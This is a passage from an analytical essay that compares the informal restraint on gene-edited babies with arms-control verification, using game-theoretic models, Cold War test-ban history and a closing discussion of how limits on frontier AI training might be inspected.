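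A clinic cannot test every cell without destroying the embryo. When the embryo is five or six days old, the clinic removes a few cells and assumes the rest match. If 10% of an embryo's cells lack the edit and the clinic tests five at random, the chance that all five look correct is 0.9^5, or about 59%. In practice the cells come from the outer layer, which forms the placenta, so they may differ from the inner cells that form the fetus. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" in 2020 a method that could confirm the edit in every cell before pregnancy.

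### The summits, the births and the moratorium calls

Scientists began stating a norm as soon as heritable genome editing looked possible. In April 2015, a Chinese laboratory reported the first edited human embryos, which could not have developed into babies. That December, an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

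Three years later, on the eve of the second summit, in Hong Kong, news broke that a team led by He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls had been born, and a third child followed from another pregnancy. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent them from infecting their children by washing the sperm, so the families did not need editing to have healthy babies.

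Professional disapproval failed to prevent the breach. Several American scientists had heard about the plan or the pregnancy before the births, and some advised against it, but none raised a public alarm. Chinese investigators later found that the team had forged its ethics approval. The penalties came only after the births. He's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

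In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium on heritable genome editing in the journal *Nature*. They wanted governments to pledge not to allow any for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could permit a particular use if it gave notice, debated the use in public and judged it justified. The plan included no treaty or inspectors. Its signatories included Paul Berg, who had led the call for a pause on recombinant DNA, and David Liu, the inventor of base editing.

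Later statements took the same position. The organisers of the third summit, in London in 2023, said that nobody had yet established the safety and efficacy of heritable editing and that the policy debate was unfinished. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year moratorium. The alliance represents companies that sell or develop treatments for patients already born. Those companies could lose public trust, and therefore money, if an edited baby came to harm, so some commercial pressure supports the norm.

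Nearly all these statements oppose heritable editing only for now, whereas most people opposed ever cloning a baby. That makes the norm easier to agree on, because people who would accept editing one day can support it alongside people who never would. But it also makes the norm depend on the technology not being ready, which may change. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who helped organise all three summits, told Undark that the technology is not ready but is "definitely getting there".

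### What holds the restraint in the United States

In the United States, the restraint on making gene-edited babies rests on a clause in the annual spending bill, a research institute's licence terms, limits on federal funding, and reputation. Congress has never passed a law that bans the practice outright. Only reputation is a norm in the strict sense. The other three are legal backstops, though a private body wrote the licence terms.

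The spending-bill clause, or rider, is about 100 words long and is known as the Aderholt Amendment, after the congressman who introduced it. Normally, a company applies to the FDA to test a new treatment on people, and the trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money acknowledging any application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification, and it treats any such application as never received. The 30 days therefore never start, and running the trial without the FDA's permission is illegal.

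Congress has to renew the rider every year, so it could lapse if members change their minds or drafters leave it out. A House subcommittee left it out in 2019, and the full committee put it back a few weeks later. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the Trump administration's support for deregulation and IVF might bring a change. Manhattan Genomics, an embryo-editing company, said it was lobbying to revise the rider. Without the rider, the FDA would no longer have to refuse trials automatically, but it would still have to judge whether a trial was safe enough.

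The rider also does not apply abroad. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy conceived with DNA from three people. The FDA treats this procedure as covered by the rider, but Zhang's team had transferred the embryo in Mexico.

The licence terms come from the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, which licenses base editing and a related method called prime editing. A spokesperson told Undark that its written licences forbid any use to modify the human germline. This ban is a private chokepoint because a company that wants to use the best tools lawfully must accept it. But the institute does not control the supply of the tools. Egli's team, for example, purified its own base-editor protein. Non-profit laboratories need no written licence for internal research. A clinic could also work in a country where the institute holds no patent, wait for the patents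 to expire in the mid-2030s, or use a different editor. The institute has no inspectors, so it would have to learn of a breach some other way before it could sue.

The bar on federal funding for embryo research, which also applies to cloning, slows the science and leaves public agencies with little say over how it proceeds. Researchers can still find other funders. The technology-transfer office of IOCB Prague, a Czech research institute, first funded the Columbia experiments of 2026, and a related foundation then took over, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026). Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos, will support the next stage.

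Reputation restrains people whom the other three do not reach, such as an American scientist with private money and a willing clinic overseas. It fails if respectable people stop refusing to associate with them, and there are signs of this. In April 2026 the Hastings Center, a leading bioethics institute, hosted a debate between a Harvard law professor and Cathy Tie, the founder of an embryo-editing company. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, objected that the event lent Tie credibility, in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, whose title alludes to Tie's past relationship with He Jiankui. Tie seemed to agree, telling a trade publication that early-stage companies do not usually get such invitations. But a society would also use debate to decide whether to keep a "not yet" rule, and the organisers could hardly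 hold one without inviting someone who wanted to end the rule.

### The companies

Tie's first company was the earliest to announce that it would pursue gene-edited babies. It launched in New York in August 2025 as the Manhattan Project and later became Manhattan Genomics. Tie said it would try only to prevent disease and wanted to work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company closed in March 2026 because of what Tie called "co-founder conflict". A successor, Origin Genomics, promised to operate only in the United States, under independent ethical oversight. In September 2026 it was testing its gene-repair technology on cells in New York. Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the company hoped to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks.

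Preventive, based in the San Francisco area, has more money. Press reports in late 2025 put its funding at $30 million. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington trained under Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR. Its advisers include one of the inventors of prime editing and Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University. The company says it wants to find out whether the newest tools can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering experiments abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. Harrington insists that the work is still preclinical, according to USC's *Build-A-Baby*.

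Bootstrap Bio, in California, makes intelligence part of its pitch, asking on its website why only the smart should have access to "smart genes". Its co-founder Chase Denecke has said the company was considering trials in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical studies, though those trials would edit genes in adults.

Some of the founders met at a conference of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025. Max Berry, a biologist and co-founder of Nucleostream, raised the idea of implanting edited embryos abroad and said that, with good funding, "you could probably get this done" in 12 to 24 months. That month, Amato thought the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients. The three professional societies estimated that it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks fully. These estimates differ partly because Berry was talking about the time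 to a first baby and the societies about the time to know whether making one is safe. A company under pressure from investors would have reason to work to the shorter timetable.

These sums are small by the standards of drug development, where a single treatment can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But breaching the norm would cost far less than developing an approved product. Harrington estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, and He Jiankui did it with a small team, so a handful of defectors could be enough to break the norm.

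### The Columbia experiments

On 1 June 2026 Egli's group posted *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The team used base editors to target PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol and the risk of heart disease, and HBG1 and HBG2, neighbouring genes in which a particular change eases sickle cell disease. It chose these targets because other researchers had already edited them in patients' cells. The team had no plan to start a pregnancy. It injected some embryos with the finished editor protein and others with RNA carrying the instructions for making it, and gave some embryos ordinary CRISPR for comparison.

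Among 77 cells from 13 embryos that received the protein, 61% had the PCSK9 edit in both copies of the gene, 23% had it in one copy and 16% had no edit. Base editing was much safer than CRISPR. The team found 25 chromosome breaks at the targeted sites in 23 cells from the CRISPR embryos. The two targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells from base-edited embryos, and a separate test found no large deletions.

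Other results were worse:

- Seven of the nine embryos that the team could check for mosaicism were mosaic.
- With the guide molecule for the HBG genes, the editor also changed DNA at 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites. At the worst of these it had altered about 37% of the DNA sequences, not far below the rate at the intended site. The PCSK9 guide produced only one detectable error, at a rate below 1%.
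- All 19 embryos that received the editor as RNA in the test of development stopped growing within the first few cell divisions. About a third of those that received the protein grew normally for several days.

The preprint concluded that clinical use "remains premature", but some press coverage was less cautious. The Hastings Center complained that words such as "precise" implied safety that the work did not demonstrate. It said the work offered, at most, evidence that base editing may avoid CRISPR's large-scale damage to chromosomes.

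Even that needed qualifying within months. When *Nature* published the study in September 2026, its title no longer contained the phrase "without chromosomal alterations". Large deletions had occurred after all, though far less often than with CRISPR, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). In some experiments the edit reached every cell of the embryo. Egli still said it was "currently not possible" to use the technique safely in patients and expected the findings to discourage anyone from trying.

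They may also have the opposite effect. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zimmer that the work gives "baby improvers" a "how-to manual". "The cat's out of the bag," said Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. A second group, led from the University of Cambridge (2026), used base editing that June to study how the gene NANOG guides early development. The Wellcome charity and the British government's Medical Research Council funded the work. Neither laboratory intends to make a baby, but through research that the norm permits, more people learn how to do what it forbids. Research on human cloning, by contrast, dwindled once scientists had a substitute.

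### Who would want it

Most couples who carry a genetic disease already have an alternative to editing. A clinic can make several embryos by IVF, test them and transfer one without the disease. Editing is the only way to have an unaffected, genetically related child when every embryo would have the disease. This happens when the disease requires two faulty copies of a gene and both parents have two, or when it requires only one faulty copy and one parent has two.

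Such couples are rare. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that they account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, and considered even that figure too high. There may be more elsewhere. According to Undark, the 2020 academies' report estimated that up to 200 couples in India would be certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and that thousands in sub-Saharan Africa might be certain to pass on sickle cell disease. Better medicine could increase the number. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* pointed out that patients whose own cells have been edited can still pass the mutation to their children. More of these patients may now live long enough to become parents.

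This would be a very small business. If a dozen American couples a year each paid a hypothetical $100,000, annual revenue would be $1.2 million, and Preventive would need 25 years to take in the $30 million it reportedly raised, before any costs. Any investor who expects a profit must therefore be counting on wider use. The investors may be acting partly from altruism, since Preventive is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose as well as a commercial one.

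Editing could also be used more widely, for couples who have some healthy embryos but too few. Amato gives the example of an older woman who produces only a couple of embryos and might need ten rounds of IVF to get a healthy one. But scientists edit embryos on the first day and test them on the fifth or sixth, so a clinic would have to edit healthy embryos along with the affected ones. Egli will next try base editing on embryos of about 100 cells, the stage at which clinics test them. If that worked, a clinic could test first and edit only the embryos that needed it. But the editor would have to reach about 100 cells instead of one, which would probably make mosaicism harder to avoid.

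Enhancement could be a far larger market. IVF led to about 96,000 American births in 2023, and if the parents of 1% of those children paid the same hypothetical price, revenue would be $96 million a year. Berry's slides at the Berkeley meeting described germline modification as "only for enhancement", since embryo testing already deals with most serious disease. Nucleus Genomics, which makes predictions about embryos' future height and intelligence, has run New York subway ads with the words "have your best baby". The company told Zimmer it sees itself as a natural pathway for bringing embryo editing into clinics.

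Nobody can yet supply most of what these customers would want. Hundreds or thousands of genes each slightly influence a trait such as intelligence, and Egli thinks an embryo may tolerate at most three to five edits. Lowering the risk of a common disease looks more practical, because a single change to PCSK9 might protect against heart disease. Such an edit also falls between treatment and enhancement, since the embryo has no disease to correct. Companies that want to widen what counts as acceptable will probably start with edits of this kind.

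They can take some encouragement from opinion polls. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, a majority in every country approved of gene editing to treat a serious condition that a baby would have at birth. But majorities in 16 of those countries called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so the answers may depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### The argument over lifting the restraint

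Harrington argues that it makes more sense to correct a disease in one cell than in billions. Harrington told KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that treating an embryo could be more precise, more efficient and cheaper than treating an adult, and would prevent damage that later treatment cannot reverse. Gene therapies for patients often cost millions of dollars each, and in 2022 a man with muscular dystrophy died from an immune reaction to one. In an interview with Connecticut Public (2025), Tie points to the many diseases that have no cure. Some supporters add that parents and their doctors should decide whether to use the technique once it is safe.

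Advocates of enhancement have a broader aim. Bootstrap Bio presents edited genes as a way to share advantages that some people now get by luck. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the group behind the Berkeley meeting, thinks AI is likely to destroy the world and hopes a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing that.

Urnov replies that doctors have a safer method in IVF, which clinics have used successfully about 15 million times since 1978. Urnov sees no reason to prefer a technique whose risks nobody can ever fully remove. This is a strong answer for couples who could have a healthy embryo by testing, but it does not help the few who could not. Since those couples could also adopt or use donated eggs or sperm, the dispute in their case is about how much having a genetically related child matters. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British policy body, argued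 in 2018 that an embryo is only a possible person, so editing it does not spare an existing patient from disease. The council compared editing to infertility treatment, which helps the parents have the child they want.

The risk would fall on the child, who cannot consent. The bioethicist Ana Iltis warned that some harms might appear only after birth, and the child could pass them on. Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University, who studies science and society, doubts that parents would remain free to choose. He imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to change a future child's skin colour. If Hurlbut is right, leaving the decision to parents would not protect them from pressure created by other parents' decisions.

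The biologist Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, takes a middle position, supporting both laboratory experiments like Egli's and a temporary moratorium on pregnancies. Preventive and Origin Genomics also say they will not go ahead until editing is safe, so in principle they accept part of the norm. The main disagreement is over who decides when it is safe. On the evidence of 2026, it is not yet safe, even for the rare couples with the best claim to it.

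### How durable the restraint has been

The first known breach of the restraint on heritable genome editing came about three years after human embryos were first edited in 2015. The restraint on cloning has lasted about 13 years from a comparable point without a confirmed breach.

The only known breach of the norm is He Jiankui's project, which produced three children. He claimed in January 2026 that all three were healthy, but no independent doctor has confirmed it. There could be other breaches, because nobody inspects fertility clinics for edited embryos. The public learned of the 2018 births because a journalist found the trial's registry entry and He wanted the credit.

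Nobody is known to have copied the experiment. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and no birth followed. By early December 2026 no one had reported another birth from an edited embryo or a clinical trial.

The norm recovered well at first. China jailed the person who broke it and tightened its criminal law, and Congress kept the American rider in place. At the end of September 2026, Stein still described making gene-edited babies as illegal. But since 2025, entrepreneurs have announced their plans and recruited respected scientists as advisers, so the recovery now looks less secure than it did in 2020.

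## How inspection makes a limit hold, and what it costs the inspected

News of He Jiankui's experiment came too late to prevent it. Verification is meant to reveal a breach sooner. A party keeps a limit when the others would probably discover cheating early enough to respond, and when their response would cancel what the cheating had gained. This can work even on a party that thinks the limit is wrong.

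The timing of discovery matters as much as its likelihood. If a state needs two years to build a secret arsenal and its rival needs one year to match it, inspectors must discover the work during the first year for the rival to catch up in time.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), turns this logic into a mathematical model. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could have kept the same balance of power for less money if they had all agreed to spend less. The usual explanation for the lack of such agreements is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect it. Their paper tries to explain why states so often refuse inspection.

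### A deal without inspectors

In the model, two states dispute something they could divide, such as territory. State A monitors and state B might arm. In each period, A either offers a settlement or takes a costly action such as war, air strikes, sanctions or a military build-up of its own. B decides whether to admit monitors, accepts or rejects any offer, and then secretly chooses whether to invest in weapons. If the investment succeeds, A finds out at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it has not yet succeeded, A might still detect the attempt.

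Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates this or acts against it. Under a deal, B does not arm, and A rewards it with a better settlement. If A catches B cheating, A stops the reward and both go back to arming or fighting.

Some deals need no inspectors because A's spies, satellites and intercepted messages are good enough. Such a deal can hold only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The symbols mean:

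- δ, the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period;
- λ, the chance that one period of secret effort succeeds;
- τ, the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded;
- S, the surplus, or what the two states together save by having a deal;
- k, what one period of effort costs B;
- G, B's gain from cheating successfully, which is the value of being newly armed minus the value of being caught and punished (W minus V in the paper).

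The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain minus the cost. The left-hand side is the most B can expect to lose. A can offer B at most the whole surplus as a reward, and B loses that reward if it succeeds, which reveals the new weapons, or if it fails and gets caught.

The table uses the invented values δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 1 and k = 0.05. Coe and Vaynman derive S and G from each side's prospects in a conflict, whereas here both are assumed.

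| Gain from cheating (G) | Temptation (right-hand side) | Detection chance needed per period (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | about 5% |
| 6 | 0.52 | about 50% |
| 12 | 1.09 | about 116%, which is impossible |

With a gain of 12, even certain detection is not enough, because B has a 10% chance of succeeding before A can respond. A faster response would help. If each period were a tenth as long, with δ = 0.995, λ = 0.01 and k = 0.005, a gain of 12 would require a detection chance of about 11% per period, or about two in three over ten periods. Coe and Vaynman reach the stronger conclusion that some level of inspection is always enough, provided it does not harm the inspected side. Their proof, in an online appendix, assumes that λ and k are very small. A treaty whose members take a year to agree on a response is closer to the version in the table.

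The size of the gain depends partly on where the parties set the limit. One secret bomb matters more to a rival with none than to one with a hundred, so a ban needs closer monitoring than a cap. Having experienced nuclear engineers also makes a country more likely to succeed quickly, which raises λ and the amount of monitoring others will want.

The surplus matters just as much. If the deal saved only 0.5 instead of 1, a gain of 6 would also need a detection chance above 100%. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that today's great powers have not suffered much from the lack of agreements, since they have had no scare comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, and that each worries the others will demand concessions elsewhere if it seems eager to negotiate. Better monitoring would not solve either problem.

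### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

When intelligence is not good enough, B can raise the chance of detection by admitting inspectors. But an inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also sees its layout, guards and other weapons. Under this transparency–security trade-off, enough access to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit.

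A deal with inspectors must therefore pass two tests. Coe and Vaynman call one the transparency requirement. It is the condition given above, with the higher detection chance that inspectors provide and with a punishment that allows for A attacking while B is exposed. They call the other the security requirement:

1 + δX − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here X is what A could expect from a conflict while B is open to inspection, N is B's value once newly armed, and V is B's value with no deal. The right-hand side is the total value of everything in dispute, now and in the future. A could exploit what its inspectors have learned, and B could expel them and start arming. If what the two sides expect from these options adds up to more than the total value in dispute, no settlement can satisfy both.

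Suppose the dispute is worth 20 in total, with δ, λ and k as before. Without a deal, A expects 11 and B expects 8, and new weapons would raise B's share to 14. The surplus is then 1 and the gain is 6, as in the middle row of the table. The security requirement holds only while X is below about 11.45, so inspections that improved A's prospects in a conflict by more than about 4% would make a deal impossible.

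Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, yet it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The agency that had hidden those weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a weapons programme. Inspectors therefore needed access to the people and places his life depended on. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether a new request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

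Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the war would not have happened. The evidence for Saddam's fear is strong, but their conclusion goes beyond it. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and the US government, which was already trying to remove Saddam, might not have been satisfied by a clean inspection report.

In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers avoided this trade-off for battleships, which they agreed to cap without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about a new one from some source. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and conscription gave a country millions of half-trained soldiers. France insisted on inspection to keep watch on Germany.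 Britain resisted because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it. The powers never agreed on limits for air or land forces.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each side could count from a distance. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exception, because satellites could lose track of the missiles' mobile launchers. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that their own government could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They later proposed intrusive inspections at a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their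 generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. The new inspections would miss some violations, but both sides thought they would catch enough.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease the trade-off by inspecting a state and reporting only whether it had complied. Both sides would have to trust the inspectors to report honestly and to keep spies out, which the United Nations teams in Iraq failed to do.

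### Which technologies are easy to inspect

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains much of the difference with two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one. Vaynman and Volpe apply it to military and civilian uses. They judge it by what a technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. An observer can tell a battleship from a cargo ship by its heavy guns and armour, but a fermenter for vaccines can also grow a biological weapon. Inspectors need more access when uses are harder to tell apart.

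Integration is how widely a country's economy and armed forces use a technology. It tends to rise as the technology becomes cheaper. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector would see besides what they came to check. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one at a drone factory might learn about dozens of military and commercial products.

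Vaynman and Volpe tested this idea on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some of these technologies changed over time, so the study covers 29 episodes.

| Combination | Episodes | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970; early spacecraft | Agreements on both |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology; early hypersonic vehicles | Some agreements, often with intrusive inspection |
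| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many agreements, with no inspectors or restricted ones |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row the dead zone. Inspectors would need a great deal of access to detect a breach there, and that access would expose too much.

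Weapons for attacking satellites are the clearest example. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit them. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. By then, armed forces and businesses depended on satellites for many other purposes. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration argued that it could not verify a full ban and that inspections would reveal too much. The talks failed even though both governments clearly wanted to explore a deal.

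Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are nearly as hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But few other industries use the technology. In 1967 West German officials feared that international inspectors would steal commercial secrets from their nuclear industry, but they raised no concern about the rest of their defences. They also thought inspection could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

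The test supports the theory, with some reservations. Vaynman and Volpe coded the cases themselves, and only five episodes fall in the dead zone. One of the five, biotechnology, did produce a treaty banning biological weapons. They count this as support because the treaty had major verification problems, but a theory is harder to refute if both a failed negotiation and a weak treaty count as support for it. It is also unclear how much states wanted limits on some of the other technologies.

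A technology can move from one row to another, as long-range rockets did. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, but in the 1970s they agreed to limit their missiles without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that by 1962 American intelligence had already found the main Soviet launch sites, but could not tell missiles from space rockets, which used the same boosters and pads. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown much larger, which made the two easier to tell apart. Both explanations are probably partly right, since satellites were still needed to photograph the silos. The example suggests that parties can make a limit easier to check by changing how and where they use the technology.

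### Where AI data centres fall

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems would look alike, and inspectors would have to search deep in a system's code to learn its purpose. States would also fear that showing the code to a rival would reveal secrets about many other weapons and products.

This is a strong argument about limits on the military use of AI, but a limit on frontier training could work differently. If the same compute threshold applied to everyone, inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for military or civilian use. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to distinguish tractors from military vehicles, but the economy would have lost its tractors. A universal threshold would likewise be easier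 to check because it would give up civilian benefits along with military ones.

Inspectors would still have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same chips, such as answering users' questions or running many small experiments. These activities can share a building, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector could learn which sites do secret work, how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, and how a leading laboratory organises its training. If frontier training stays in shared data centres, a limit on it falls in or near the dead zone.

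Two changes could reduce how much inspection exposes. If companies did all their largest training runs at sites used for nothing else, inspecting them would be more like inspecting uranium enrichment. Inspectors would still have to go inside to see what the chips were doing, but they would see less of the companies' other work. Alternatively, governments could limit the data centres themselves. A very large one takes time to build and uses as much electricity as a city, so a rival could probably find it without inspectors, as the Admiralty expected to find battleships. This option has a serious drawback, because a cap on buildings would also restrict the computing power available for running AI models that the limit was never meant to stop.

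Daley writes that frontier compute "sits uneasily between the cases" of missile silos and biotechnology. That seems right, because where it falls between them depends on what the rule forbids and how companies arrange their work. The data on past weapons cannot settle the question, because Vaynman and Volpe left out most means of production and components such as microprocessors. AI chips and data centres would therefore not have qualified for their list. A partial exception is their nuclear case, which they coded by the capacity to make bomb material.

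### Three inspections or seven

Even a well-designed inspection system leaves some chance of missing a breach, and governments have to decide how much risk they can accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. By February they were asking for seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union would accept two or three.

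The number of inspections the United States sought had already fallen a long way. Time's *world test ban chronology* puts it at 20 in 1960. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) describes a later range of 12 to 20 and then an offer of eight to ten. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that inspection was generally unnecessary and that he accepted two or three only for the sake of agreement. He often said that more than three would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a history of the talks.

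American officials also disagreed with one another. William Foster, who ran the government's disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union and thought intelligence might explain up to half of them. The official position was ten inspections, but Foster would accept six, as the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) records. Twelve days later, at a White House meeting, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that six, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed, believing that with careful planning the Soviet Union could carry out a useful series of tests without detection, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963).

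The number of inspections greatly affects the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose that 25 events a year remained unexplained and that six of them were secret tests. If inspectors picked sites at random and always recognised a test, three inspections would catch at least one test 58% of the time, and seven would do so 90% of the time. Whether 58% is enough depends, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, on what the Soviet Union would gain from a few secret tests and what both countries would save by having a ban, neither of which seismologists could determine.

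Confusion made the gap harder to close. The Soviet side believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four inspections in an informal conversation. Dean said the figure had been eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present. In April 1963 the Americans and British apparently suggested 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year, according to a press report of the time, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three. In August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which could be detected without inspectors. Underground testing continued.

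Governments can also change the standard without any new evidence about what instruments can detect. In the 1970s American officials asked whether verification was "adequate". The Reagan administration instead demanded "effective" verification, with more emphasis on inspections inside the other country, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. *The politics of verification* (1993) argues that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then treated them as a fatal flaw. It concludes that adequate verification was feasible and that the reluctance of several administrations was the larger obstacle. Some of the doubts had a basis, though. Daley notes that a country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, although it was uncertain how well this would work in practice.

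### What the model leaves out

In 1963 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union behaved like the single decision-maker that Coe and Vaynman take each state to be. Thompson, in *Memorandum from Thompson to Rusk, April 5*, suggested that the Soviet military might have accepted three inspections only reluctantly, under pressure from Khrushchev. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, the position of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, hardened as a treaty came closer.

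Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic quarrels are so difficult only because the trade-off is severe. If inspections were harmless, each side could admit enough inspectors to satisfy the other side's hawks. This fits Khrushchev's complaints about spying. It fits the American debate less well, because McCone objected that the proposed system would miss Soviet tests and that the tests might be valuable. More inspections might have answered his concern about detection, but some officials opposed a ban for other reasons. The Joint Chiefs had earlier wanted to resume testing because they thought stopping delayed weapons development.

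The model also assumes no false alarms, so A never sees signs of cheating when B is innocent. Coe and Vaynman say in a note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain, because B might comply and still be punished. If each period brought a 5% chance of a false alarm and any alarm ended the deal, an honest state's chance of getting through 20 periods would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. With dozens of suspicious tremors a year, a test ban that worked this way would have collapsed within weeks. The inspections under discussion in 1963 would have remedied this by letting each side investigate an alarm before responding. An agreement on AI training would need something similar if ordinary work on a cluster of chips could look like a forbidden run.

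Firms do not appear in the model either. Its states arm to gain bargaining power, whereas a company might break a training limit to release a better product before its competitors. A government that wanted to comply could miss a company's violation or ignore it. Daley expects laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers to do much of the checking under an AI agreement, although each has its own secrets. Companies can also shape the rules. During the talks on the 1993 chemical weapons treaty, the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspection to protect its trade secrets. But a government can usually order its own inspectors into a domestic company's buildings, and they pose less of a military threat than a rival's would, so the trade-off should be milder within a country than between rival countries.

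The calculation also leaves out norms, which could affect it in two ways. Cheating would cost more if skilled people demanded higher pay to take part or refused altogether. In the earlier example with a gain of 6, raising the cost k from 0.05 to 0.3 cuts the required chance of detection from about 50% to about 20%. Norms could also raise the chance of detection if they led people inside a forbidden project to report it. Foreign intelligence missed much of Iraq's weapons work until Saddam's son-in-law defected, although he did so over a family quarrel. But people who disapprove of a project do not always speak up. The scientists who knew about He Jiankui's plan, for example, stayed silent.

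## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons: the record with and without inspection

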